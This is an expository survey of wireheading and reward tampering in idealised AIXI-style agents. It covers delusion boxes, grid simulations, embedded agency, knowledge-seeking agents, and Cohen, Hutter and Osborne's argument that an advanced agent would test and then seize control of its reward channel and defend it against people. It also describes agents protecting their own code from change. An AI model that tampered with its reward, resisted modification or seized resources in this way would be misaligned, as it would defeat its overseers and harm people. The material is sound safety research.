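A prediction-seeking agent does best when its input is easy to predict. If an ideal predictor initially gives its true environment probability $p$, it makes roughly $-\log_2 p$ errors before it predicts everything correctly. For $p = 2^{-1000}$, the agent could expect about 1,000 errors. The environments that contain a delusion box may together have started with a probability of, for example, $2^{-30}$, so the agent needs only about 30 errors to learn that it has a box. It then programs the box to output a trivial sequence, such as endless zeros, and makes no further errors.

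The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for the knowledge-seeking agent. This agent gains by ruling out environments that were consistent with its history, which it can do only with inputs it could not have predicted. It learns nothing more about the inner environment from the output of its own program in the delusion box, so it has to let the real observations through to find out which of the many worlds with such a box it lives in. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will not consistently use the box, which leaves room for occasional use, perhaps to find out what the box does. Their argument is for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

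Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeker, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information from the world, because only the reward in its percept is false. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they become blind to the world. The reward-seeker, which is the most like AIXI of the three agents that use the box, therefore remains the most capable afterwards.

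Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments, not theorems. Their argument about the reward-seeker is still hard to fault if one accepts its premise that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. But AIXI explores only where it expects to gain from exploring, so a particular AIXI agent might never discover the box, even though it would certainly use it if it did.

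### When the agent can lose its code

These agents cannot die, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program. In each cycle, the agent now outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run.

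For comparison they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They then show that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, under two conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can see the true output of the inner environment, including the true reward, alongside the altered reward.

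The original program sets the box to give a reward of 1 for as long as it runs, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton has taken over. Maximising reward is therefore equivalent to maximising the original program's survival. The task the designer built into the reward no longer affects what the agent does, and the agent watches the world only for threats to its code.

This gives some support to Hutter's conjecture that an agent which has wireheaded would still act to preserve itself. However, the equivalence with survival depends on the first condition. It holds where keeping the reward high takes an intelligent agent, for example because somebody might come and unplug the box. If the environment could also replace the agent with a tiny program that only kept the box set to 1, the original agent would expect just as much reward afterward as before and would have no reason to resist. Ring and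 Orseau prove the equivalence only for an agent that knows its environment, and consider it reasonable to expect the same of one that has to learn.

Ring and Orseau sketch how the other agents might behave. A goal-seeker needs true observations to stay safe but false ones to satisfy its goal in the delusion box. It might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If the goal is within reach and not too dangerous, it might pursue it in the real world instead. The prediction-seeker can also resemble a survival agent, but it risks a wrong prediction each time it observes the world. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it needs to be intelligent to learn, but staying intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything new, so it does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four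 for a general artificial intelligence because it behaves as designed, though this does not mean it would do what people want.

### Wireheading in a simulated grid

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis that Hutter co-supervised, presents rough approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. These agents search small mazes of tiles for a dispenser, a tile that gives a reward with some fixed probability. The program samples a few hundred possible futures and looks only a few steps ahead, whereas AIXI considers every possible future.

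To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue tile to the maze. An agent that steps on it changes its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward equal to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it explores the maze as usual, looking for the dispenser, but as soon as the blue tile is within six steps, it gives up the search and goes straight there. Every action then earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and does nothing useful.

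The demonstration fits the earlier finding that a short horizon protects the source of reward, since the tile had no influence on the agent from seven steps away. But two features of the set-up make the result less surprising. First, the reward on the blue tile is so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it would be worth ten million per cycle. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 would have to weigh the attempt against the reward it could get by behaving as intended. Second, the agent could hardly head straight for a tile it had never visited unless its model of the maze already predicted what the tile would do. The demonstration therefore shows what such an agent does with an opportunity it understands, without testing whether it would discover the opportunity. It also does not test Ring and Orseau's prediction about survival, because nothing in the maze threatens the agent.

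Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the same software. They list six things an agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the agent's beliefs, and the rule that updates its beliefs. The reward function's input determines which of these are worth corrupting.

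| Reward computed from | What becomes worth corrupting | Tested in simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| The true state of the world | The reward signal and the reward function | Yes, both |
| The agent's observations | Also the observation and the function behind it | Yes, both |
| The agent's beliefs | Also the beliefs and the rule that updates them | No |

The bottom row comes from an attempt to prevent tampering. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If the reward depends instead on how clean the robot believes the room to be, closing its eyes doesn't help, because it still believes the dirt is there. But those beliefs are also data in a computer's memory, and a robot that could inspect and edit its memory might write in whichever belief yields the most reward. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs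 perfectly would have any reason to do this.

Their experiments covered the other four targets, using grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. One was Aslanides's original demonstration. In the others, the blue tile made the reward function return the maximum in every state, replaced the agent's observations with gold on all sides, or altered the function that produces observations so that the agent saw gold on all sides. The agents wireheaded in each variant. Limited computing power sometimes made them miss the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. The experiments confirm that the argument does not depend on where in the chain the agent intervenes. As in the original, though, the agents had a ready-made tile for wireheading.

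Majha and colleagues also propose defining an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if access to its own internal parts makes it behave differently from an agent that can affect only the outside world. They concede that this definition would also cover an agent that repaired a mistake in its own observation function. As with the diamonds and rocks, telling a repair from tampering requires knowing what the designer intended.

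### The agent as a physical machine

In the simulations, programmers decided beforehand which of its own parts an agent could alter, but a physical machine has no preset list of alterable parts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes between an agent that acts on its environment from outside and one that is another physical system, made of parts that can change. AIXI is the first type. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing his thoughts.

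AIXI's definition includes a reward channel but no reward register, which would be a place inside the agent that stores the reward and that the agent might edit. In the cleaning robot example, the camera, scoring program, memory cell and wire are all part of the environment, so AIXI can learn about them as it learns about anything else. The theory does not treat the processor that computes AIXI's choices as part of the environment.

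Nate Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* uses two games to show how this can reduce an agent's reward. Both use AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. In the first game, a robot running AIXItl holds cargo worth $1 and wants to trade it for another robot's cargo, worth $100. The other robot will agree only if it can read a short program in the first robot's memory that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo. AIXItl controls what the robot does but not what the rest of its memory contains, so it can never meet this condition, however long it trains, even though a trivial program written for the game wins easily.

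The second game is more realistic. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting its partner, but only after a long calculation that heats up its processor. The partner can measure the heat, and a cautious partner will defect in response, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs in every cycle and has no way to stop, so it runs hot and gets 1 point instead of the 2 that a cooler machine would get.

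In the discussion that follows the essay, Soares agrees that a physical AIXI would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on its input if this raised its reward. But he argues that it would not pay a penny to keep a cosmic ray from damaging the code with which it reasons. This is because AIXI's formula takes a maximum at each future step, which assumes that AIXI will choose every later action in the same way, whatever happens in the environment. An environment program can represent a broken wire, so AIXI will plan around it, but no such program can represent AIXI choosing its later actions by a different rule.

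In *The Problem with AIXI*, a defender of AIXI suggests giving it more information through a scanner that reads the state of each of the machine's transistors and sends the result to its input. AIXI would then learn to predict the scanner's readings very accurately, and would know how its hardware works in as much detail as anyone could want. The critic replies that AIXI would still be confident that damage to its body would leave its memory unharmed, because it would treat the scanner as one more instrument that reports on the outside world.

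Several readers of Soares's essay thought it underrated AIXI. The environment programs AIXI considers include some in which its actions stop having any effect after a certain event, such as the destruction of a motor or a processor. If the evidence favours such a program, AIXI will expect to lose reward after the event and will try to prevent it. It doesn't need to understand that it runs on the processor. The objection seems right about total destruction, at least where the agent has seen similar machines fail or has temporarily lost power itself. But this reasoning doesn't help with an accident that gives no warning and happens only once.

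Partial damage is harder for AIXI to represent, because a damaged agent continues to act, but differently. To model this, an environment program would have to ignore AIXI's actions and substitute those of the altered agent. Such programs exist, but they are computable and AIXI is not, so they can contain only an approximation of an altered AIXI. Similarly, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the class of environments that the first one considers. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, since any machine people actually built would be an approximation too.

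Hutter's view is known only secondhand, from a reader of *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. According to this reader, Hutter does not expect the problem to matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching what it does. Just as someone writing on paper sees their hand, AIXI would watch its arm through its camera and build a model of its hardware. The reader adds that this model may leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions.

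That exception covers most of what Soares is worried about, so Hutter's argument is an incomplete reply on self-protection. It also raises a worry about the source of reward. An AIXI-style robot might understand its reward process perfectly even if it hardly understood its own processor, because it could learn about the camera, the scoring program and the wire by observation. It would need that knowledge to tamper with them.

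This also limits how far Ring and Orseau's result about survival applies to AIXI. Their mortal agents use a modified formula in which the next action comes from whatever code the environment returns, so they can foresee the loss of their code and act to prevent it. Unmodified AIXI would take control of its reward just as readily and defend the parts it knows carry its actions and reward, but it might not notice that its processor was overheating. A builder could hardly rely on this flaw for safety, because the agent could do a great deal of damage before it failed, and an engineer who wanted a durable machine would try to fix the flaw.

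Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct correction. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single model to predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. They test it on the simplest environment they can think of, where the agent's only input is a reward that copies its last action, so the agent controls its reward directly. If it outputs 1, it receives 1. They prove that even here, for some sequences of actions, the model never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match the action. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. The model does learn every deterministic environment if they rescale its predictions into proper probabilities.

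Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses an oracle that lets its class of environments include agents as powerful as itself, so it can treat its own behaviour as part of the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest, defining intelligence for an agent that the environment computes and can modify. In the paper's most extreme version, the agent is only a group of bits on the environment's tape, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

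Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI both improve the agent's model of itself, but the agent still tries to maximize the sum of the reward numbers it receives. If it understands its own hardware better, it can identify more parts to protect and more places where it could alter those numbers.

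## Rewards for survival and for knowledge

An animal's reward comes from its own body, so no one else has to reward it for eating. Hutter thinks that robots may need something similar. A robot that people reward only for its work should eventually learn to look after itself, because a damaged robot works badly and gets less reward. But it may run perfectly until its battery is almost flat, then stop permanently and receive zero reward from then on, which leaves it too little time to learn to prevent this. Hutter lists reflexes, innate behaviour, an internal reward tied to the condition of the organs, and a protected childhood as the things that help animals avoid this problem. Lower animals rely more on reflexes and innate behaviour, while humans rely more on years of protection in childhood.

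Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, for example in the dopamine system. They therefore call the usual picture of reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" in the outside world gives the rewards, seriously misleading for animals. They depict the organism as a learning system plus an internal environment that contains the critic. For AIXI, too, the body is part of the environment, so a stomach is outside the decision-maker, just as a teacher's keypad is.

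Something still has to determine which bodily conditions produce reward. In animals, evolution did this by favouring rewards that helped their bearers to reproduce.

### The search for the best reward

Singh and colleagues turn this idea into a search problem. They take a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions $r$, a distribution of environments $E$, and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole history $h$. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

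$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

The agent never receives $F$. It spends its life learning to maximise $r$, and the researchers then check how much fitness this produced.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one environment to the next. Eating relieves hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

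| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one penalized thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Results were best when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by an extra 0.04. Some other reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agent drank a lot and ate too little.

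The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Two closed boxes contain food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so fitness cannot rise above zero until then. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent a higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05). The agent learned to open boxes in the first half of its life, when doing so had no benefit, and already knew how when the food arrived, whereas an agent with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

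The best reward differs from fitness because these agents are limited. They learn by trial and error, and a penalty for thirst lets them learn immediately what they would otherwise have to work out from many failed meals. If an agent could perfectly maximise its expected reward over the same distribution of environments, no reward would work better than fitness itself. AIXI plans perfectly, but it starts from the universal prior rather than from the worlds its builder expects, so a penalty for thirst might still save it time. However, AIXI would then keep avoiding thirst even in a place where thirst no longer mattered.

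Neither grid gives the agent a way to interfere with its own hunger signal. With the reward function in the table, an agent that jammed the signal at "not hungry" would receive at least 0.5 on every step while it starved.

Singh and colleagues still act as outside judges, since they write the fitness function and pick the winner. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without a central selector. Its agents hunt for food in a two-dimensional physical world, and each inherits a reward function from its parent. Births and deaths depend only on an agent's own age and energy, so the population can grow or shrink. The researchers expect rewards that contribute to population growth to spread. Rewards can evolve this way without a judge, but they may produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

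### Hutter's survival argument

Hutter argues that an agent whose reward serves its survival would probably not tamper with that reward. With no humans to manipulate, it might hack directly into its reward input, but this is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He therefore expects AIXI to resist doing so, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences.

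This argument depends on confusing the purpose of the reward with the agent's aim. A builder may tie reward to battery charge to help the robot survive, but AIXI maximises the reward itself, and death matters to it only because the rewards end. Hacking the reward is therefore a mistake for AIXI only if it ends the rewards so early that the total is lower despite the higher reward per cycle.

Suppose a robot's gauges give it an average reward of 0.7 per cycle, its horizon is 10,000 cycles, and it has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal accident in each cycle. It could also fix its reward at 1 without losing any time.

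| What the robot does | Reward per cycle | Risk of death per cycle | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its reward alone | 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,425 |
| Hacks and stops recharging (flat after 200 cycles) | 1 | 1 in 10,000, until the battery is flat | 198 |
| Hacks and keeps recharging | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,321 |
| Hacks and keeps recharging, at double the risk | 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 4,323 |

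Hutter's comparison with drugs fits the robot that stops recharging, but his argument does not apply to the robot that hacks and keeps recharging. AIXI would choose that second plan if it could foresee the results. Even if hacking made the robot's life more dangerous, the risk would have to rise to about 1.93 in 10,000, almost double, before honesty brought more reward. The robot would also have more reason to protect itself after the hack than before, since each further cycle would bring a reward of 1 instead of 0.7.

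Hutter's argument is stronger if the robot learns about its battery only through the reward, because a reward stuck at 1 would remove its only warning that the battery was running down. But AIXI also receives observations, so a robot that can see its battery gauge, or count the cycles since it last recharged, doesn't need that warning.

Tim Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem*, an essay on machine intelligence in general, has a good reply to the comparison with drugs. Tyler writes that a wirehead isn't necessarily idle, because its pleasurable state may take effort to maintain. Heroin addicts, for example, need cash to fund their habit, which can lead to crime and violence. Tyler also counts bank robbery and counterfeiting as human shortcuts to reward, and says such behaviour stays fairly rare because societies act against it, mainly through policing. If he is right, human wireheads are rare partly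 because of outside enforcers, which an agent rewarded for its own survival was supposed not to need.

Neither evolution nor an agent's current goals would do much to stop an AIXI-style agent from wireheading. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) observes that evolution shapes organisms to avoid faking their input signals. But selection works by removing fakers that leave fewer offspring, and a single new machine has no such ancestry. Even among organisms, selection would not remove a faker that went on feeding and breeding as before. Tomasik adds that many agents may avoid wireheading because they don't know how to do it or can see that it would frustrate their current goals, though he calls the argument speculative. AIXI has no goal apart from the reward number, so wireheading would not frustrate its goals.

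Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, although many believed such machines would choose not to do it. The calculation supports Yampolskiy's conclusion for AIXI with an internal reward. Hutter's conclusion holds for an agent that values its intact code directly, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, because that agent has no reward number to fake.

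### Death as missing probability

All of these totals count death as zero reward from then on, as AIXI itself does with the missing probability that Martin and colleagues read as its risk of death. The probability goes missing because some environment programs stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so they stay in the universal prior. For an environment model $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the shortfall is

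$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a),$$

where $e$ runs over the possible percepts. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action, and Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has exactly the same value as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

This is why the sign of the rewards matters. If a designer lowers every reward by the same amount, the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent has ten cycles left and three options. A safe route gives 0.4 per cycle. A risky route has a 50% chance of immediate death and otherwise gives 0.6 per cycle. The third option is certain death before any further reward.

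| Option | Original rewards | All rewards lowered by 1 | Lowered by 1, with death also scored −1 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Risky route | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The agent takes the safe route with the original rewards but chooses certain death after the shift. If the designer lowers each reward by less than 0.2, the safe route is still best. Between 0.2 and 0.6 the agent prefers the risky route, and beyond 0.6 it prefers to die. The last column shows the remedy of giving death an explicit reward and lowering it along with the others.

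Martin and colleagues prove how an agent that already knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

This matters for internal rewards, because it seems natural to make the rewards for hunger and pain negative. In the experiment with the boxes, the best reward function gives a hungry agent either −0.01 or −0.05, and the agent is always hungry for the first 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues' agents can't die, so the negative rewards do no harm and may even help. The agents start with estimates close to zero for every action, so negative rewards make untried actions look better than familiar ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness-based rewards did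 badly in the food-and-water grid because they could not encourage exploration in this way. But if an AIXI-style agent had the same reward function, could die, and had a horizon that ended before the food appeared, it would get the most reward by dying immediately.

AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its world is, but its sample is biased because it observes only the cycles it survives. Suppose that every action carries a 1% risk of death, and that AIXI initially gives equal weight to this world and to a safe world with otherwise identical percepts. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous world by 0.99. After 500 cycles the odds are about 0.0066 to 1, so AIXI is more than 99% sure that it is safe, although the next action is as risky as the first. Fewer than 1% of such agents would survive that long. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the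 path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. Its estimates for actions it has never tried need not fall. An agent that has always kept away from a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it, and Hutter's robot could likewise go on believing that a hack it had never attempted would be dangerous.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that gained by dying would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and its designers would not have to specify or enforce a limit on what it may do. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. Another problem is that the agent might tamper with its reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0, an agent that fixes its reward at 0 does exactly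 as well as one that dies, so it has no particular reason to choose death. If its input also accepts positive numbers, it does better to hack its reward and stay alive.

### Information as the payoff

In 2011 Laurent Orseau proposed an agent that ignores reward and seeks knowledge. Its payoff is information, which it calculates from its own predictions, so it needs neither a teacher nor a gauge. There are two main versions. In the notation of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of $-\log \xi$, where $\xi$ is the probability that its weighted mixture of environments gives to what it perceives. Surprising percepts therefore count for more. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013, maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. If $w(\nu)$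 is its probability for environment $\nu$ before a percept and $w'(\nu)$ its probability afterwards, the gain in bits is

$$\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\,\log_2 \frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

The two measures are equal when every environment in the class is deterministic, but they differ when there is noise. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to one environment and 0.2 to another, and can either run a test that settles which is right or watch a fair coin toss. The test result has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, all of which is information about the environment. The coin toss has a higher entropy, 1 bit, but gives no information about the environment. The entropy-seeker therefore watches the coin, and will still prefer it on every later toss, while the information-seeker runs the test.

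In the earlier lever-and-lamp example, a knowledge-seeker would have no preference between pressing and waiting in cycle 4, because either action would reveal which program was right.

The information-seeker gains nothing by controlling its own inputs, because a percept that it writes itself doesn't help it tell apart the environments in which it has that power. The total it can gain is also limited. In the example above, it can expect to gain 0.72 bits over its whole life, however long that is, whereas an agent that seizes its reward channel collects the maximum reward in every remaining cycle.

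The entropy-seeker is less secure because, if its world contains a real source of noise, it could connect its input to that source and get an endless supply of surprise. Ring and Orseau found that a knowledge-seeker would not consistently use a delusion box, but they studied an agent of this kind in a setting where environments are deterministic programs, so the finding doesn't carry over to a noisy world. A physical information-seeker might have a weakness too. If it could edit its memory, like the cleaning robot that rewrites its own beliefs, it could raise its score without learning anything. Orseau's definitions place the calculation of the score outside the environment, where the agent's actions cannot reach it.

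*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both versions of the knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. In any such environment, the agent eventually does as well, by its own measure, as one that knew the environment from the start. AIXI has no such guarantee, partly because it stops exploring when it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward. A knowledge-seeker is rewarded for exploring, so it doesn't have to choose between exploration and reward. The paper also gives an example with two environments that only one action can tell apart, where a knowledge-seeker may fail to seek knowledge if its probabilities don't add up to one. The missing probability, which stands for death in AIXI, is a problem here, but rescaling the probabilities removes it.

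The optimality result compares the agent with its informed rival starting from the situation the agent has already reached, so it doesn't count any damage the agent did on the way. This is relevant to the most obvious objection to knowledge-seekers, that they serve no human purpose. Such an agent would test a drug on a patient if it would learn more that way than by leaving the patient alone, and the patient's recovery would matter to it only as data. It also might not study what people want to know. Whether a drug works is one bit of information, while the arrangement of the sand grains on a beach could provide billions, if it helps distinguish between possible environments.

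Curiosity can be useful, as it was for the agents that learned to open boxes before there was any food. But those agents were curious about boxes because Singh and colleagues had chosen their reward for its effect on fitness. To make a knowledge-seeker study diseases instead of sand, someone would have to add a reward for the right kind of knowledge and decide who or what would judge it.

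## What the agent takes its reward to mean

Even a perfect judge would have to send its verdict to the agent. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would have an incentive to tamper with this message, however good the judgement. Their thought experiment assumes a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is always right, and the designer wants an agent that raises it.

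The agent runs on a computer, so a camera points at the screen, a character-recognition program reads the digits, and the computer gives the agent the result as its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers telling the agent to improve the world instead. He has seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions to carry out that instruction, though he doesn't think it is impossible. AIXI could receive the sentence only as an observation, and would use it only to predict its rewards.

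Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for what happens next because it implies that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward correctly. Here the reward is correct by assumption, and the problem arises because something physical has to deliver it.

### Two hypotheses and a piece of card

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means close to it.) If the box has shown 0.62, 0.65 and 0.64, the camera has recorded the same three numbers, so both hypotheses fit the history. Both will also fit a longer history, as long as the camera works and nothing blocks its view of the box.

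The agent can use a piece of card to test whether its reward follows the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the proximal hypothesis). Suppose the box shows 0.8 and the agent holds a card reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The reward is 0.9, so AIXI drops every program in which the reward follows the box regardless of what the camera records. AIXI is right to drop them, because the reward depended on the camera all along and the distal hypothesis was accurate only while nothing came between the camera and the box.

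The agent can't tell from the card whether the reward depends on the camera, the recognition program, the wire or a memory cell. It doesn't need to know, because a false picture also changes the number at every later stage.

No experiment could refute the hypothesis that reward is whatever arrives at the agent's input. The agent can change what the camera sees without changing the box, but it can't make the reward it receives differ from what arrives at its input. Cohen and colleagues conclude that their idealised agent can never distinguish the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

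An ordinary mishap might even serve as the test before the agent runs it. Suppose a fly lands on the lens and the recognition program reads 0.8 as 0.3. A program that always prints the number on the box no longer fits the history. An exception for that cycle would fix it, but specifying one cycle in a thousand takes about 10 bits. A program that traces the light into the camera needs no exception, provided it already has to model the fly to predict the agent's other observations.

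### The six assumptions

The argument from this point to disaster depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview.

| Assumption | Does AIXI satisfy it? | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | Yes, since it considers every computable environment | A system built for one narrow task may not need any |
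| It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | Yes, by definition | Cohen has designed an agent that deliberately does not |
| Its prior does not make the distal hypothesis far more probable than the proximal one | This depends on the universal machine and the task | An agent that only plays chess |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Only if its horizon is long enough | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
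| Its possible actions include some that would give it secure control of its reward | This depends on where its builder puts it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the rewards end |
| It can beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win | Yes, once it has learned enough | An agent no more capable than the people around it |

For AIXI, then, the argument depends mostly on the prior, how much the agent loses by testing, and its opportunities for control. The prior is the hardest to check. A builder can inspect the room and choose the horizon, but two agents with different priors may behave identically until one of them picks up a card. For trained systems, the assumptions about forming hypotheses and planning matter just as much. Cohen concedes that rational planning isn't guaranteed, but expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce it unless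 someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

Given the assumptions about control and opponents, tricking the camera with a card leads to catastrophe. An agent that has confirmed the proximal hypothesis will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. One of the interviewers suggests that it might just seal itself in and hold up pieces of paper. Cohen responds by asking what would happen if a comet came. The agent would reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million if it could.

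This follows from AIXI's formula. Once the reward stays at 1 whatever the agent does, the agent gives up no reward by adding protection, so even a tiny improvement in security raises the total reward it expects. People would want to use some of the same energy to grow food, and would be competing for it with a more capable agent. Cohen also doubts that other AI systems could protect people from the agent. If those systems would also take control of their own rewards given the chance, the more advanced agent could offer to keep all the systems' rewards at the maximum, and they would have no reason to refuse.

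Cohen says the argument turns uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about its assumptions. He concedes that agents advanced enough to satisfy those assumptions could be another 80 years away, though he thinks this is unlikely.

### What a test is worth

A small calculation shows how strongly the prior must favour the distal hypothesis to keep AIXI from testing. Suppose only two programs are left and the proximal one is 2 bits longer, so its probability is 0.2, as in the lever example. The agent gets 0.8 per cycle for honest work. If the proximal hypothesis is true, it could get 1 per cycle by covering the camera. The agent loses 1 unit of reward by testing and has 999 cycles left afterwards.

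With probability 0.2, the test reveals a way to gain 0.2 in each of 999 cycles. The expected gain is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 999 \approx 40$, and the agent loses 1 by running the test. Otherwise, the agent goes back to work and has lost only that 1.

| Extra bits in the proximal program | Its probability | Expected gain from testing, before the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 40.0 |
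| 4 | 0.059 | 11.8 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.8 |
| 20 | about one in a million | 0.0002 |

The test stops being worthwhile when the proximal program is about 8 bits longer. In general, if tampering would add $g$ per cycle for $N$ cycles and the test costs $c$, AIXI runs the test as long as the number of extra bits $d$ satisfies

$$2^{d} < \frac{gN}{c} - 1.$$

Doubling the horizon therefore adds about one bit to the bias a designer needs. With 99 cycles left, the limit is about 4 bits, and with a million it is only about 18. A high honest reward also helps, as it did with the operator's button. At 0.99 per cycle, the limit with 999 cycles left drops to about 3 bits.

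The agent needs much less confidence in the proximal hypothesis if it can test it first. Suppose it had to choose between working and covering the camera for good, and that the box would fall to 0 if it stopped working. Covering the camera would then be worth 0.2 × 999, or about 200, against about 799 for working. The agent would have to be more than 80% sure of the proximal hypothesis before it covered the camera. With the test available, a probability of about half a percent is enough.

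A loss of 1 in reward is a high estimate for holding up a card, which takes a moment and might itself bring a higher reward. But the loss would be much larger if people were watching. If there were a 5% chance that they would see the card and end the rewards for good, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain in the 2-bit case. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment with little expected loss of reward, such as waiting for a fly.

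### A prior that rules out the test

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and nobody has settled which machine is right. This complicates building the bias into the universal prior, even though 8 bits would have been enough in the example.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. It changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, so enough data make up for a bad start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee. AIXI's beliefs determine which actions it tries, and it learns to predict rewards only for the actions it takes. A bias against an action can last forever, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct it.

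Their most striking example is the dogmatic prior. Take any policy $\pi$ that a computer can follow, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of all environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

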